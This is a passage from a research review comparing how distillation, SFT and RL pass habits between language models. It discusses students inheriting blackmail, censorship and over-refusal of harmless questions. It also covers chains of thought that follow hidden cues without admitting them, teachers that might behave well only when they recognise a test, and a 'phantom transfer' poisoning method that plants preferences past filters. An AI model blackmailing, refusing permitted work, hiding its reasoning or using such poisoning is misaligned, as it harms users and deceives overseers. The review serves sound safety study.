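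A July 2026 study by CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds distilled models for finance, reported the opposite result. The company's founder, posting as cgorlla, described it in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach OpenAI's GPT-OSS models to solve finance problems, then tested them on 152 matched pairs of questions. Each pair matched a question about China, such as the Great Leap Forward, with one about a comparable subject elsewhere, such as the Holodomor. Four judge models scored each answer from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores differed by 45.45 points between the two kinds of question. Every student stayed within one point of the model it had started from.

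The two studies differ in at least three ways that could explain the conflict:

- CTGT's training data covered only finance and, according to a passage that a critic quoted from its write-up, included just 220 training prompts. The Llama student learned from 20,000 examples on many subjects.
- GPT-OSS had already been through extensive post-training, whereas the Llama student was a bare base model with no settled way of answering such questions.
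- CTGT did not use plain trace distillation. It inserted a hint at the point where the student's reasoning went wrong, then trained on the next 100 tokens of the corrected continuation with reverse KL. Reverse KL on the student's own text also failed to pass on the habit of answering in Spanish in Piskorz and colleagues' experiment.

CTGT's result is therefore good evidence that narrow distillation of this kind can work without passing on censorship, but it does not show that this holds for distillation in general. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* presented the findings as undercutting US officials' fears about Chinese models, but noted that the study tested only one pairing and did not establish a mechanism. CTGT also has a commercial interest in the subject, although it does not use Chinese models in the ones it sells to customers.

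### Deleting examples and replacing them

The most practical finding from the Gemini experiments concerns small groups of prompts. A judge model found 540 of the 10,000 prompts where either Gemini's or OLMo's response included roleplay, and 734 where either response mentioned a date. The team then changed the responses to just one of these groups. The pattern was the same for roleplay prompts and blackmail as for date prompts and date confusion:

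| Responses to the selected prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Does the student show the habit? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | OLMo's | Yes |
| OLMo's | Gemini's | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Yes |
| Deleted | OLMo's | No |

The first two rows show that the teacher's responses to 5% to 7% of the prompts largely determined whether the student acquired the habit. Deleting these date prompts had almost no effect, although deletion removes Gemini's responses to them just as replacement does. The student still learned to doubt the date from Gemini's other responses.

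Blackmail was easier to pass on than date confusion. Many different groups of Gemini responses increased it, including responses to only 89 prompts from a safety dataset that one of the models had refused. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses in the data, and only the responses to date prompts had a larger effect than their number would predict.

The open-model work reproduced the contrast for blackmail. Deleting 844 prompts related to roleplay left Nemotron's blackmail rate at 26%. Replacing Gemma's responses to those prompts with responses from a Qwen chat model, which blackmailed in 2% of runs, lowered the rate to 8.7%.

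Adding examples also changed the student's answers about China. The researcher wrote 660 new prompts on sensitive Chinese topics and mixed them into the Llama student's training data. The student's rate of false denials rose to 48% when the censoring Qwen model answered these prompts, and fell to around 5% when Gemma answered them honestly.

A separate project on OLMo 3 7B suggests that deletion can work when the harmful examples are distinct and the filter catches nearly all of them. Researchers scored 25,000 SFT examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a given habit, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most habits, this did no better than removing examples at random. The same methods worked much better when half of the training data was risky financial advice, which makes models misaligned. A judge model caught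 97% of the bad examples, and removing everything it flagged cut misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero.

Most of the habits in the OLMo project had no such distinct source. Training on coding problems alone brought out many of them, so the researchers suspected that the starting model already had them and that SFT merely made it act like an assistant. Refusal was the main exception. Altering the examples also has limits, since a model retrained on responses with all bold formatting removed used bold in just as many answers as before.

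### What gets past the filter?

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that mild versions of a habit get through the filter and the student generalises from them. The roleplay result fits this well. A filter for blackmail would probably not flag a story or a character sketch, but Google DeepMind's team thinks Gemini blackmails because it readily takes on roles. A student that learns to roleplay as readily may then treat the email test as a story in which its character is supposed to blackmail someone.

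Stricter filtering doesn't necessarily catch mild distress. In the negative-emotion experiment, the researcher combined several passes of the judge, which removed 1,988 responses instead of 1,011, but the student's average score fell only from 0.68 to 0.63. Of the newly removed responses, 93% had never scored above 2 out of 10. If mild distress in the text is the cause, much of it must be too faint for the judge to detect.

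Another explanation is that the student infers a whole persona. Pretraining exposes a model to many kinds of writer, including other AI assistants. SFT then gives the student evidence about which of them to resemble, and the student may adopt traits of that persona that never appear in the training text.

A simplified calculation shows how this could make deletion fail. Suppose two personas are equally likely for the student at first, and each of the 9,460 Gemini responses without roleplay is 1% more probable under the first persona than under the second. Together, these responses make the first persona $1.01^{9460}$, or about $10^{41}$, times as likely as the second. Deleting the 540 roleplay responses leaves that factor unchanged. Replacing them could cancel it if each replacement was about 19% more probable under the second persona, which is conceivable if the two personas handle roleplay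 very differently.

The data are evidence against simple versions of this idea. If the student inferred a single Gemini quality, all three traits should have followed the teacher's, but negative emotion did not. The student also doesn't have to believe it is its teacher to inherit a trait. When the researcher removed every Gemma response that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names, the Qwen student stopped identifying as Gemma but expressed as much negative emotion as before.

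A third explanation is that the training prompts don't cover some situations. If none of them resembles a user who keeps rejecting the model's answers, the model has to fall back on habits from pretraining or on the nearest examples it has seen. This could explain why Gemini's negative emotion depended on the prompts and the base model rather than on the teacher. By itself, it can't explain date confusion or blackmail, which changed with the teacher while the prompts stayed the same. But it may explain why replacing responses works better than deleting them, since a replacement still gives the student an example of what to do in that situation.

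### Speaking like Claude and claiming to be Claude

The best evidence that style can suggest a persona comes from a 2026 experiment on what models call themselves. The researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several AI models and removed every example that named a model or a developer. They then fine-tuned other models on the remaining answers and asked them questions such as "who do you work for lol". For comparison, they used answers written by people.

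After training on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, the OLMo 3 32B base model claimed to be Claude in 52.8% of its responses, compared with 2.8% after training on the human-written answers. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised the share of responses in which it claimed to be GPT from 45.5% to 70.5%. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect on this model.

Several details suggest that the effect comes from associations learned in pretraining. It was larger in base models with more recent training data, which contains more AI-written text, and the old Pythia model showed no significant effect. The students usually named an older, better-known model from the teacher's family instead of the teacher. Rewriting Claude's answers in broken "caveman" English removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three models tested, so the cue was mostly in the style. In the third,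 DeepSeek-V3.1, a 66-point increase shrank to 28 points, which suggests that the content also contributed.

One exploratory experiment suggests that a student can adopt a teacher's style and name while its earlier training continues to determine its political answers. A large Qwen chat model trained on Claude's answers claimed to be Claude 40.3% of the time, but it kept its own positions on 20 sensitive questions about China. In all five of its answers on Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China, while Claude hedged every time. The experiment had only one training run per condition and 22 questions about identity.

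### Phantom transfer

If pretraining gives different models similar associations, someone could use those associations to plant a preference. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemma 3 12B to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to respond concisely to 52,000 ordinary instructions. They discarded responses that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target. A judge model, given a description of how the attack worked, then removed any response in which it detected a favourable attitude. One of the remaining responses was "A software intermediary", which answered a request to explain what an API is.

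Students from other model families still acquired the teacher's preference. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite religion, leader or country, after training on the filtered data with one further defence applied. The rate stayed near zero for students trained on responses from a neutral Gemma.

| Target | 10% of data removed at random | Second pass by an informed judge | Another model paraphrases every response |
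|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Llama, Qwen and OLMo students also acquired preferences from Gemma's text, but the strength of these preferences varied widely. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%. Open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, transmitted preferences much better than prompts with few reasonable answers.

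Other researchers doubt that the filters removed all of the relevant meaning. One suspects that an expert on Catholicism would notice a slight slant in every response. Some of the published examples support this doubt. The first filters passed a sympathetic message that began "Oh, love, how dreadful" and a list that included bin liners. Both sound British, and the second judge removed them. Draganov and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict which of the four targets a response's teacher had, or whether the teacher was neutral. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so individual responses did contain a faint signal. But removing everything the classifier flagged stopped only the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 Mini.

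Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar links between wording and subjects during pretraining. The preference survives paraphrasing, which fits that view because a paraphrase changes the exact words but keeps much of the framing. Phantom transfer is therefore probably a faint effect of meaning, but nobody has identified which features of the text carry it. It is also puzzling that students usually acquired less of the preference from unfiltered text in which a steering vector made the teacher express it openly than from the subtle text. The short answers in these data differ greatly from reasoning traces, so the effect may not be equally strong in those traces.

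### Can a developer leave the bad habits behind?

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025) proposes using distillation to remove bad tendencies. Suppose a model becomes capable through RL in environments where it often cheats, and the cheating makes it generally untrustworthy. The developer couldn't leave out those environments without losing the useful skills the model learned there. But once the model has those skills, the developer could train it to stop cheating on one set of tasks, collect its responses on those tasks, filter out any remaining cheats and use the rest to train a weaker model that was never misaligned. Distillation takes far less compute than the original RL, so the developer could try this many times.

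Redwood Research considers such methods only mildly to moderately promising and lists ways they could fail. Some bad responses may be too subtle to filter. The responses may also reveal enough about the teacher for the student to develop a similar internal structure, even if no single response is bad. Or the training may recreate whatever caused the misalignment.

Results published since then make the first two concerns more serious. Filtering failed to remove negative emotion, blackmail and false statements about China, even though the teachers and students came from different families. The proposal's central example distils the RL-trained model back into its own base model, which adds the risk of subliminal learning through shared weights. A student from another family would largely avoid that risk but could still inherit habits through ordinary text.

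The replacement experiments are more encouraging for the proposal, because training the teacher to behave well on the chosen tasks before it writes responses is closer to replacing bad examples than to deleting them. With OLMo's responses on a few hundred prompts, the Gemini student lost a habit the rest of its data would otherwise have taught it. The failed blackmail transfers and CTGT's null result also show that a student can learn from a teacher without taking on all of its habits.

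Replacing responses, however, requires a second source of good ones, and the developer has to know which prompts to change. The link between roleplay and blackmail was not obvious, and the Google DeepMind team found it by swapping the responses to one part of the OLMo data at a time and rerunning the blackmail test each time. This search requires a test that reveals the habit, and a developer would not have one if the teacher behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

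## What do side-by-side comparisons of the methods show?

The teacher-swapping experiments held the student model fixed and changed the text it learned from. A matching test of training methods would hold the model and the problems fixed and change only the training signal. That takes a lot of computing, so most researchers instead compare models that companies have already released, grouped by how their developers taught them to reason. These studies have reported differences in how much models depend on their reasoning, how safely they behave, how often they get facts wrong, and how they divide their effort between easy and hard problems. But the groups usually differ in more than the training method, and some of the reported differences disappear once the models' histories are taken into account.

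### Does the reasoning change the answer?

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared eight open models: three chat models prompted to reason step by step, two RL-trained reasoning models (Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B) and three of DeepSeek's distilled students. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions from five datasets covering common sense, general knowledge, puzzles set in short stories, the law-school admission test (LSAT) and graduate-level science.

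Lewis-Lim and colleagues had each model answer once before reasoning and once after. The distilled models changed their answer in 65% of cases on average, the chat models in 25% and the RL-trained models in 24%. The researchers conclude that distilled models depend heavily on their reasoning, while the other models often use theirs to justify an answer they already had.

Their accuracy figures suggest a less interesting explanation for part of the gap. The table gives the percent accuracy of three related 32-billion-parameter models before and after reasoning.

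| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | QwQ-32B (RL-trained) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, five options | 87 → 86 | 84 → 87 | 19 → 86 |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 87 → 82 | 85 → 90 | 86 → 86 |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 34 → 36 | 40 → 93 | 37 → 80 |
| Graduate-level science | 36 → 47 | 40 → 64 | 38 → 61 |

A score of 19% is about what guessing among five options would give. The distilled model had probably learned many of the answers, since a chat model from the same family scored 87% without reasoning. It may have been unable to give a sensible answer in the required form without reasoning first, as it was trained to do. The two smaller students were at or near chance on most of the tests. A model that picks at random from five options will change its answer about 80% of the time after reasoning, however it reasons, so the 65% partly measures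 how poorly these students perform without a chain of thought.

The 24% average for the RL-trained models is also misleading. QwQ-32B's accuracy on the analytical questions rose by 53 percentage points, so it must have changed at least 53% of its answers there, because accuracy can't rise by more than the share of answers that change. On these questions, reasoning greatly improved the accuracy of both the RL-trained and distilled models but barely improved the chat model's.

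Lewis-Lim and colleagues also looked inside the process with *confidence trajectories*. They cut the chain of thought after each step, asked the model for an answer, and recorded the probability of the answer it would eventually give:

$$c_i = p(\text{final answer}\mid \text{question},\ \text{first } i \text{ steps of reasoning})$$

Suppose a model chooses C. If the probability of C rises from 0.25 to 0.40 to 0.95 as reasoning steps are added, the reasoning seems to have produced the answer. If the probability starts at 0.93 and barely changes, the answer was probably determined before the reasoning began.

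The chat models' confidence stayed mostly flat, except on the science questions. The distilled models' confidence rose, often sharply at the last step. Qwen3-32B usually resembled the chat models, while QwQ-32B's confidence fluctuated even when its answer stayed the same. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take the late jump as a sign that the distilled models needed the entire chain. But the last step often states the conclusion, which would produce a jump whether or not the earlier steps were necessary. Flat confidence is also ambiguous, because a model can check an answer properly and find that it was right.

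### Reasoning towards a cue without admitting it

The same study added cues to the common-sense and science questions. One was a Stanford professor's opinion, and the other was an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. A judge model counted an acknowledgement only if the chain of thought gave the cue as a reason for the answer. The table gives the acknowledgement rates in percent, corrected for accidental switches.

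| Model | Professor, common sense | Professor, science | Metadata, common sense | Metadata, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chat models | 1–4 | 1–11 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Qwen3-32B (RL-trained) | 40 | 42 | 68 | 44 |
| QwQ-32B (RL-trained) | 42 | 41 | 72 | 33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33 | 43 | 41 | 17 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 34 | 51 | 7 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42 | 46 | 2 | 0 |

The distilled students admitted to the professor cue about as often as the RL-trained models did, even at 7 billion parameters. This agrees with the 48% that Chua and Evans found for DeepSeek's largest Llama student. But the two small students almost never admitted to the metadata cue, and the large one did so less often than the RL-trained models. Size clearly plays a part. Some of the gap remains among the 32-billion-parameter models, but that comparison includes only one distilled student.

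The smaller distilled models and the RL-trained models also differed in when they became confident in the cued answer, which acknowledgement rates can't show. In the smaller distilled models, confidence often started low and rose as the reasoning led the model towards the cued answer, though the model never acknowledged using the cue. In the RL-trained models, confidence was already high before the first reasoning step and stayed high, even when the model credited the cue.

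Whether a chain of thought influences the answer is therefore a separate question from whether it is candid. A researcher who tests faithfulness by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes might judge the small students' chains faithful, while one who looks for an admission would favor the RL-trained models' chains. The contrast between the methods is less certain, because a student that can't answer without reasoning will show rising confidence in its final answer whether or not there is a cue.

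### Toxicity, stereotypes, refusals and leaks

The broadest comparison of the three training labels comes from Kini and colleagues, who set reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters against instruction-tuned baselines. They scored only the final reply, not the reasoning. Among their tests were these:

- For toxicity, the model continued an offensive passage, and an automatic scorer rated the continuation.
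- For stereotyping, the model agreed or disagreed with statements such as "Rich people are smelly", and a judge model looked for stereotyped replies.
- For ethics, the model had to call an everyday action "wrong" or "not wrong". These were harmless questions, so a refusal counted as a fault.
- For privacy, the prompt contained personal details of five people, and the model had to decide whether to reveal one of them. Three worked examples showed it either refusing such requests or complying.

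The table gives the averages for each group in percent. (The leak rates for GRPO are means of the results for individual models.)

| Measure | Instruction-tuned baselines | SFT on traces | GRPO | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity, told not to be toxic | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyping, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
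| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Privacy leaks after examples of refusing | 22.4 | 82.7 | 14.0 | 5.1 |
| Privacy leaks after examples of complying | 96.5 | 88.2 | 81.3 | 49.7 |

Taken at face value, the comparisons suggest that SFT does the most damage, RL makes models biased, and distillation protects privacy. Kini and colleagues draw roughly these conclusions and say that the GRPO models regress the most on bias.

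The first difficulty is that the baseline column pools the baselines of all the groups, even though each group has its own. The GRPO models' baselines were unusually low in toxicity, averaging 9.7%, compared with 24.0% for the SFT models' baselines. Measured against each group's own baselines, toxicity under neutral instructions rose by 21.7 points with GRPO, 18.0 with SFT and 0.3 with distillation, which reverses the order of GRPO and SFT in the pooled comparison. When the instructions forbid toxic text, SFT still comes out worst. The small figure for distillation averages large changes in opposite directions, from a fall of 16.9 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student to a rise of 11.5 in the Llama student.

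The groups are also so small that one model can determine a result. The GRPO average for stereotyping comes from three models that scored 43.0%, 0.0% and 0.2%. For ethics refusals, the three figures are 46.4%, 0.2% and 0.7%. Both high scores come from DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the supposed effect of RL on prejudice is almost entirely due to this one model.

The paper's summary figure makes the damage look more uniform than it was. It shows reasoning models scoring worse than their baselines in all six areas of the audit, but it takes the safety scores from the distilled models, the stereotyping scores from the GRPO models and the other four from the SFT models. On privacy, for example, it shows the SFT models' sharp drop but omits the distilled models, which leaked less than the baselines.

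### Where the models came from

Developers' descriptions of these models show further overlap among the three labels. The "SFT" group consists of s1.1 models from simplescaling, which says it improved on an earlier version by replacing reasoning traces from Google's Gemini with traces from DeepSeek-R1. The "distillation" group consists of DeepSeek's students, which also learned by SFT from traces made during R1's development. Both groups therefore learned by the same method, from closely related teachers. Their data differed in amount, with about 1,000 examples for s1.1 and 800,000 for DeepSeek's students, and in range, since DeepSeek's set also included general tasks. The difference between SFT and distillation can't explain the gap between 82.7% and 32.0% in ethics refusals.

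The smallest SFT model, simplescaling's *s1.1-1.5B*, represents its method particularly poorly. Its model card lists it as "Not evaluated" and recommends the 32-billion-parameter version. It had learned to imitate long reasoning, but in Kini and colleagues' tests it solved 42.4% of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 49.8% for the model it started from.

DeepScaleR's history matters even more, because Luo, Tan and colleagues made it by further training DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student with RL. Its proper baseline is therefore that student, which Kini and colleagues also tested. The table compares the relevant models, with figures in percent.

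| Measure | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | DeepScaleR (the same student after RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 11.9 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Stereotyping, neutral instructions | 16.0 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.0 | 49.8 | 46.4 |
| Privacy leaks after examples of refusing | 42.2 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Privacy leaks after examples of complying | 96.3 | 40.0 | 50.5 |

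DeepScaleR looks very different from the instruction-tuned model, but it has hardly changed from the model it was trained from, except that it leaks more when the examples encourage leaks. The RL still improved its maths considerably, raising its AIME 2024 score by 14.3 points to 43.1%, according to Luo and colleagues. This fits the earlier calculation, in which outcome RL doesn't change a habit that has no effect on correctness. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it comes much closer to isolating the effect of RL than the group averages do.

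Kini and colleagues checked whether the rise in toxicity came from training on mathematics. They tested DeepCoder, a second RL-trained model that had trained on programming problems, and found a toxicity of 23.9%, almost identical to DeepScaleR's. They took this as evidence that GRPO itself was responsible. But DeepCoder started from the same distilled student as DeepScaleR, according to Agentica's *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*. The student and both RL-trained models score between 23.3% and 23.9%, so the simplest reading is that neither round of RL affected toxicity.

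The rest of the GRPO group has a similar problem. Qwen3-4B was probably distilled, and its listed baseline is an instruction-tuned model that Alibaba released later. Neither Qwen3-4B nor DeepScaleR was produced by applying RL to its listed baseline.

The baseline is doubtful for some of the distilled students too. *unsloth/DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B*, an overview on a model-hosting site, lists the 1.5-billion-parameter student's base as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics. Because the student wasn't built from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it can't have lost that model's good behaviour, and may never have had it. Any difference between the student and the Instruct model combines the effects of DeepSeek's traces, Alibaba's extra mathematics training and the absence of Alibaba's instruction tuning.

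Some apparent changes in disposition may also be changes in format. In a test on news questions from 2023, the 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model gave exactly the expected answer 2.5% of the time, compared with 11.0% for its baseline. Including expected answers that appeared within longer replies raises the figures to 20.6% and 19.6%. The ethics test may have had the same problem, since it required a verdict of one or two words. The smallest s1.1 model "refused" every harmless question at first, but none after being shown five worked examples. The larger s1.1 models refused even more often with the examples, so format can't be the full explanation.

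### Does a larger drift mean worse behaviour?

Kini and colleagues suspect that the regressions come from drift. They measured how far the 1.5-billion-parameter models had moved from the instruction-tuned baseline. The figures are KL divergences per response. For comparison, the first column shows how far ordinary instruction tuning had moved the baseline from its own base model.

| Prompts | Instruction tuning | GRPO (DeepScaleR) | SFT (s1.1) | Distillation |
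|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 13.4 | 8.5 | 294.3 | 12.3 |
| Ethics, neutral instructions | 8.6 | 19.3 | 409.6 | 26.6 |
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 23.4 | 345.7 | 474.2 | 357.4 |

Their explanation for such large numbers uses the chain rule for KL divergence. A response consists of reasoning followed by an answer, and the total divergence splits accordingly:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{response}}=\mathrm{KL}_{\text{reasoning}}+\text{average of }\mathrm{KL}_{\text{answer, given the reasoning}}$$

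Suppose two models diverge by 0.15 per token, on reasoning that is 2,000 tokens long and an answer that is 2 tokens long. The reasoning adds 300 to the total divergence and the answer adds 0.3. The total can therefore be large even if both models, given the same reasoning, assign the same probabilities to the final answer.

The rule explains why long traces inflate the total, but it also makes the total a weaker warning sign. Users see the answer, and the audit scored only the reply, but the divergence between answers can be anywhere from zero to the total. For example, two models could both call an action "wrong" 60% of the time, one immediately and the other after 2,000 tokens of deliberation. Their full responses would differ greatly, even though their verdicts would have the same distribution.

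The measurements partly support this. The SFT model had drifted furthest on all three kinds of prompt and also behaved worst on several tests. But a larger divergence did not always come with a larger change in behavior. On ethics questions, DeepScaleR's refusals rose 46 points with a divergence of 19.3, while on toxicity prompts, toxicity rose only 12 points with a divergence of 345.7. On the news questions, DeepScaleR and the distilled model had drifted less than a model does in ordinary instruction tuning, yet they declined to answer questions about events after their training about half as often as the baseline. The amount of imitation training doesn't explain the ranking either, since the model trained on 1,000 examples drifted much further than the one trained on 800,000.

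### Facts remembered and forgotten

A model *hallucinates* when it states something false as if it were true. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve reasoning models on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the much harder SimpleQA. It grouped the models by training pipeline and compared each with a related non-reasoning model. The table shows the percent accuracy for a selection of these pairs, with the non-reasoning model first.

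| Pipeline | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| RL only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| RL only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
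| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

All four models trained with both distillation and RL improved on both tests. The three trained with RL alone got worse on average, as did the five trained with distillation alone. Yao and colleagues conclude that combining the two methods reduces hallucination and that using either alone increases it.

The pairs are uneven, however. One of the four full-pipeline comparisons is between Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and the same model with it switched off. Both sides have the same weights, so the comparison can measure the effect of reasoning while answering but not the effect of training. R1 is compared with a finished chat model, whereas the RL-only models are compared with base models. R1 also has far more parameters than any of the RL-only models. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they compared released models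 without controlling the training data or the number of updates.

The best-matched pair in their results is DAPO-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which both started from the Qwen2.5-32B base model. Averaged over the two tests, the base model scored 36.9%, the RL-trained model 32.2% and the distilled model 35.2%. Factual recall fell more with RL than with distillation, which is the opposite of what the forgetting experiments would suggest. But the training data could easily account for the 3-point gap, because DeepSeek's distillation data included factual questions, while DAPO's RL training used only mathematics.

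Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of hallucination, because a model that never finishes its answer scores the same as one that invents something. Yao and colleagues found two faults that were specific to reasoning models. In *flaw repetition*, a model repeats itself, sometimes until it runs out of space. In a *think-answer mismatch*, the reply contradicts the reasoning. One distilled model decided in its reasoning that Freddie Keppard had founded a band, then named Fred Hager in its reply. On TriviaQA, 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong responses showed repetition and 4.3% showed a mismatch. The model got 65.6% of the questions wrong, so the two faults affected at most 12.5% of all questions and could explain more than half, but not all, of its 20-point drop in accuracy.

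Training can also make a model's confidence a less accurate guide to whether it is right. Yao and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and measured confidence as the share that agreed with the most common answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.146 to 0.120 after the full pipeline in GLM-4-Z1-32B, but grew by 0.042 in DeepMath-Zero and by 0.015 and 0.073 in two distilled models. They also looked for signs of uncertainty in the models' internal activity, but nine of the ten results in the table for that experiment are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, so the table may contain the wrong numbers.

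The amount a model's weights changed did not predict how much accuracy it lost. GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights changed the most of any model Yao and colleagues measured, but its accuracy improved. DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA, although its weights changed less than a hundredth as much.

Other evidence contradicts the good result for the full pipeline. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tested R1, QwQ-32B and several of DeepSeek's students on three benchmarks and found much more hallucination than in their non-reasoning counterparts. R1 thus does better than its non-reasoning counterpart in one study and worse in the other. The studies used different kinds of test. TriviaQA requires a model to recall a fact, whereas one of the three benchmarks requires it to judge which of two answers is true. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds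 growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more but treats the effect of the full pipeline as unresolved.

### Thinking longer about harder problems

People take longer to solve harder problems, and some reasoning models roughly do the same. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether distillation preserves this pattern. They gave arithmetic, logic and common-sense problems to R1, DeepSeek-V3, the six distilled students and six instruction-tuned models from the students' families. They then correlated the logarithm of each model's reasoning length with the time people took on the same problems.

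The correlation was 0.64 for R1, and averaged 0.34 for its students and 0.53 for related instruction-tuned models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to. The students were thus less human-like than the instruction-tuned models, even though their average accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.0%. The researchers conclude that a human-like allocation of effort emerges from reinforcement and that imitation passes on only the verbosity.

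The results suggest that these students learned to write at length but not when to do so. The claim about reinforcement learning has much weaker support, because R1 was the only RL-trained reasoning model in the study and is about ten times the size of the largest student. DeepSeek-V3, prompted to reason, reached 0.56, so most of R1's score doesn't depend on the training that distinguishes it from V3. The study didn't include the natural comparison, an RL-trained model from the same base as one of the students.

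The proposed mechanism also conflicts with the main result. Hu, Peng and colleagues argue that a student multiplies its starting model's length by a fixed factor of about 2.44, however complex the problem. If the length of every response grew by that factor, its logarithm would change by a constant:

$$\log(2.44\,C)=\log C+\log 2.44$$

Adding a constant to every value doesn't change a correlation, so uniform lengthening would have left it at 0.53. It fell to 0.34, so the students lengthened some responses much more than others, in a pattern that didn't follow human difficulty. The factor of 2.44 is therefore only an average. It is also calculated from tokens per correct answer, which mixes length with accuracy.

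The sampling method may be one reason for the uneven lengths. Every model in the study chose its most likely token at each step, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues note that DeepSeek's model cards recommend some randomness for the distilled models to prevent endless repetition. A student stuck in a loop would write thousands of tokens even on an easy problem. Rerunning the students with the recommended settings would show how much of the drop is due to the sampling method.

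### What a clean test would look like

The trouble with all these comparisons is that a released model carries its entire history with it, as it did in Young's study of twelve reasoning models. A clean test would train every version from the same weights and on the same problems. The starting point would need enough instruction tuning to reason when prompted and to answer in the required form, since otherwise a failure to follow the format could pass for a disposition. Five versions would separate most of the explanations:

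| Version | Source of the reasoning text | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted reasoning | The starting model, unchanged | The habits present before training |
| SFT on its own correct answers | The starting model | The effect of SFT as such |
| Outcome RL | The model's own rollouts | The effect of the reward |
| Distillation from the RL version | The RL version | The method, with similar reasoning text |
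| Distillation from outside teachers | Several unrelated models | The effect of the teacher |

The central comparison is between the third and fourth versions, the model trained with RL and the student that imitates it. If they end up with the same habits, the content of the reasoning matters more than how a model acquires it. If they differ by more than repeated runs of one method do, the training signal has its own effect. The outside teachers should include some with known and different habits, such as one that often defers to professors and one that rarely does. If imitation passes on the habit, each student should defer about as often as its teacher. If every trained version departs from the prompted one in the same direction, the likely cause is learning to reason at length, by whatever method.

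The researcher should also compare versions that are equally good at the task. Otherwise, as with sycophancy, they could mistake a difference in skill for an effect of the method. One way to match the versions is to save copies of each regularly during training and compare the copies that solve, say, 60% of a set of unseen problems. Plotting each habit against accuracy throughout training would be better, because the result might depend on the accuracy level chosen.

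The same judge would then score every version on the same cues, and repeated runs without a cue would measure accidental switches. The judge should read the reasoning and the reply separately. Unfinished and badly formatted responses need their own category so that they don't count as refusals or false statements.

Comparing the methods reliably takes several training runs of each, because two runs of one method can differ due to their random seeds. In the blackmail experiment, three copies of one student ranged from 21% to 31%. Suppose that RL leaves a model with an influence rate of 20% and distillation leaves one with a rate of 15%. With 1,000 cued questions per model, the random choice of questions gives each rate a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the 5-point gap would be statistically significant if runs didn't vary. But if the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, the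 gap between a single RL run and a single distilled run has a standard error of about 5.9 points, which is larger than the gap itself. Detecting the difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would then take about eleven runs of each method.

This is affordable with small models. Kim and colleagues have trained most of the versions in the table from one 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, though they measured only skill. Training a similar set from an instruction-following model, with several runs of each version, would let researchers compare the versions on cues, sycophancy and refusals.

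## When several methods are stacked, which stage decides?

In a clean test, each version of a model would receive only one kind of training, but leading models usually receive several, often SFT on text from other models followed by RL. RL may then alter or remove a trait that the model learned from a teacher during SFT.

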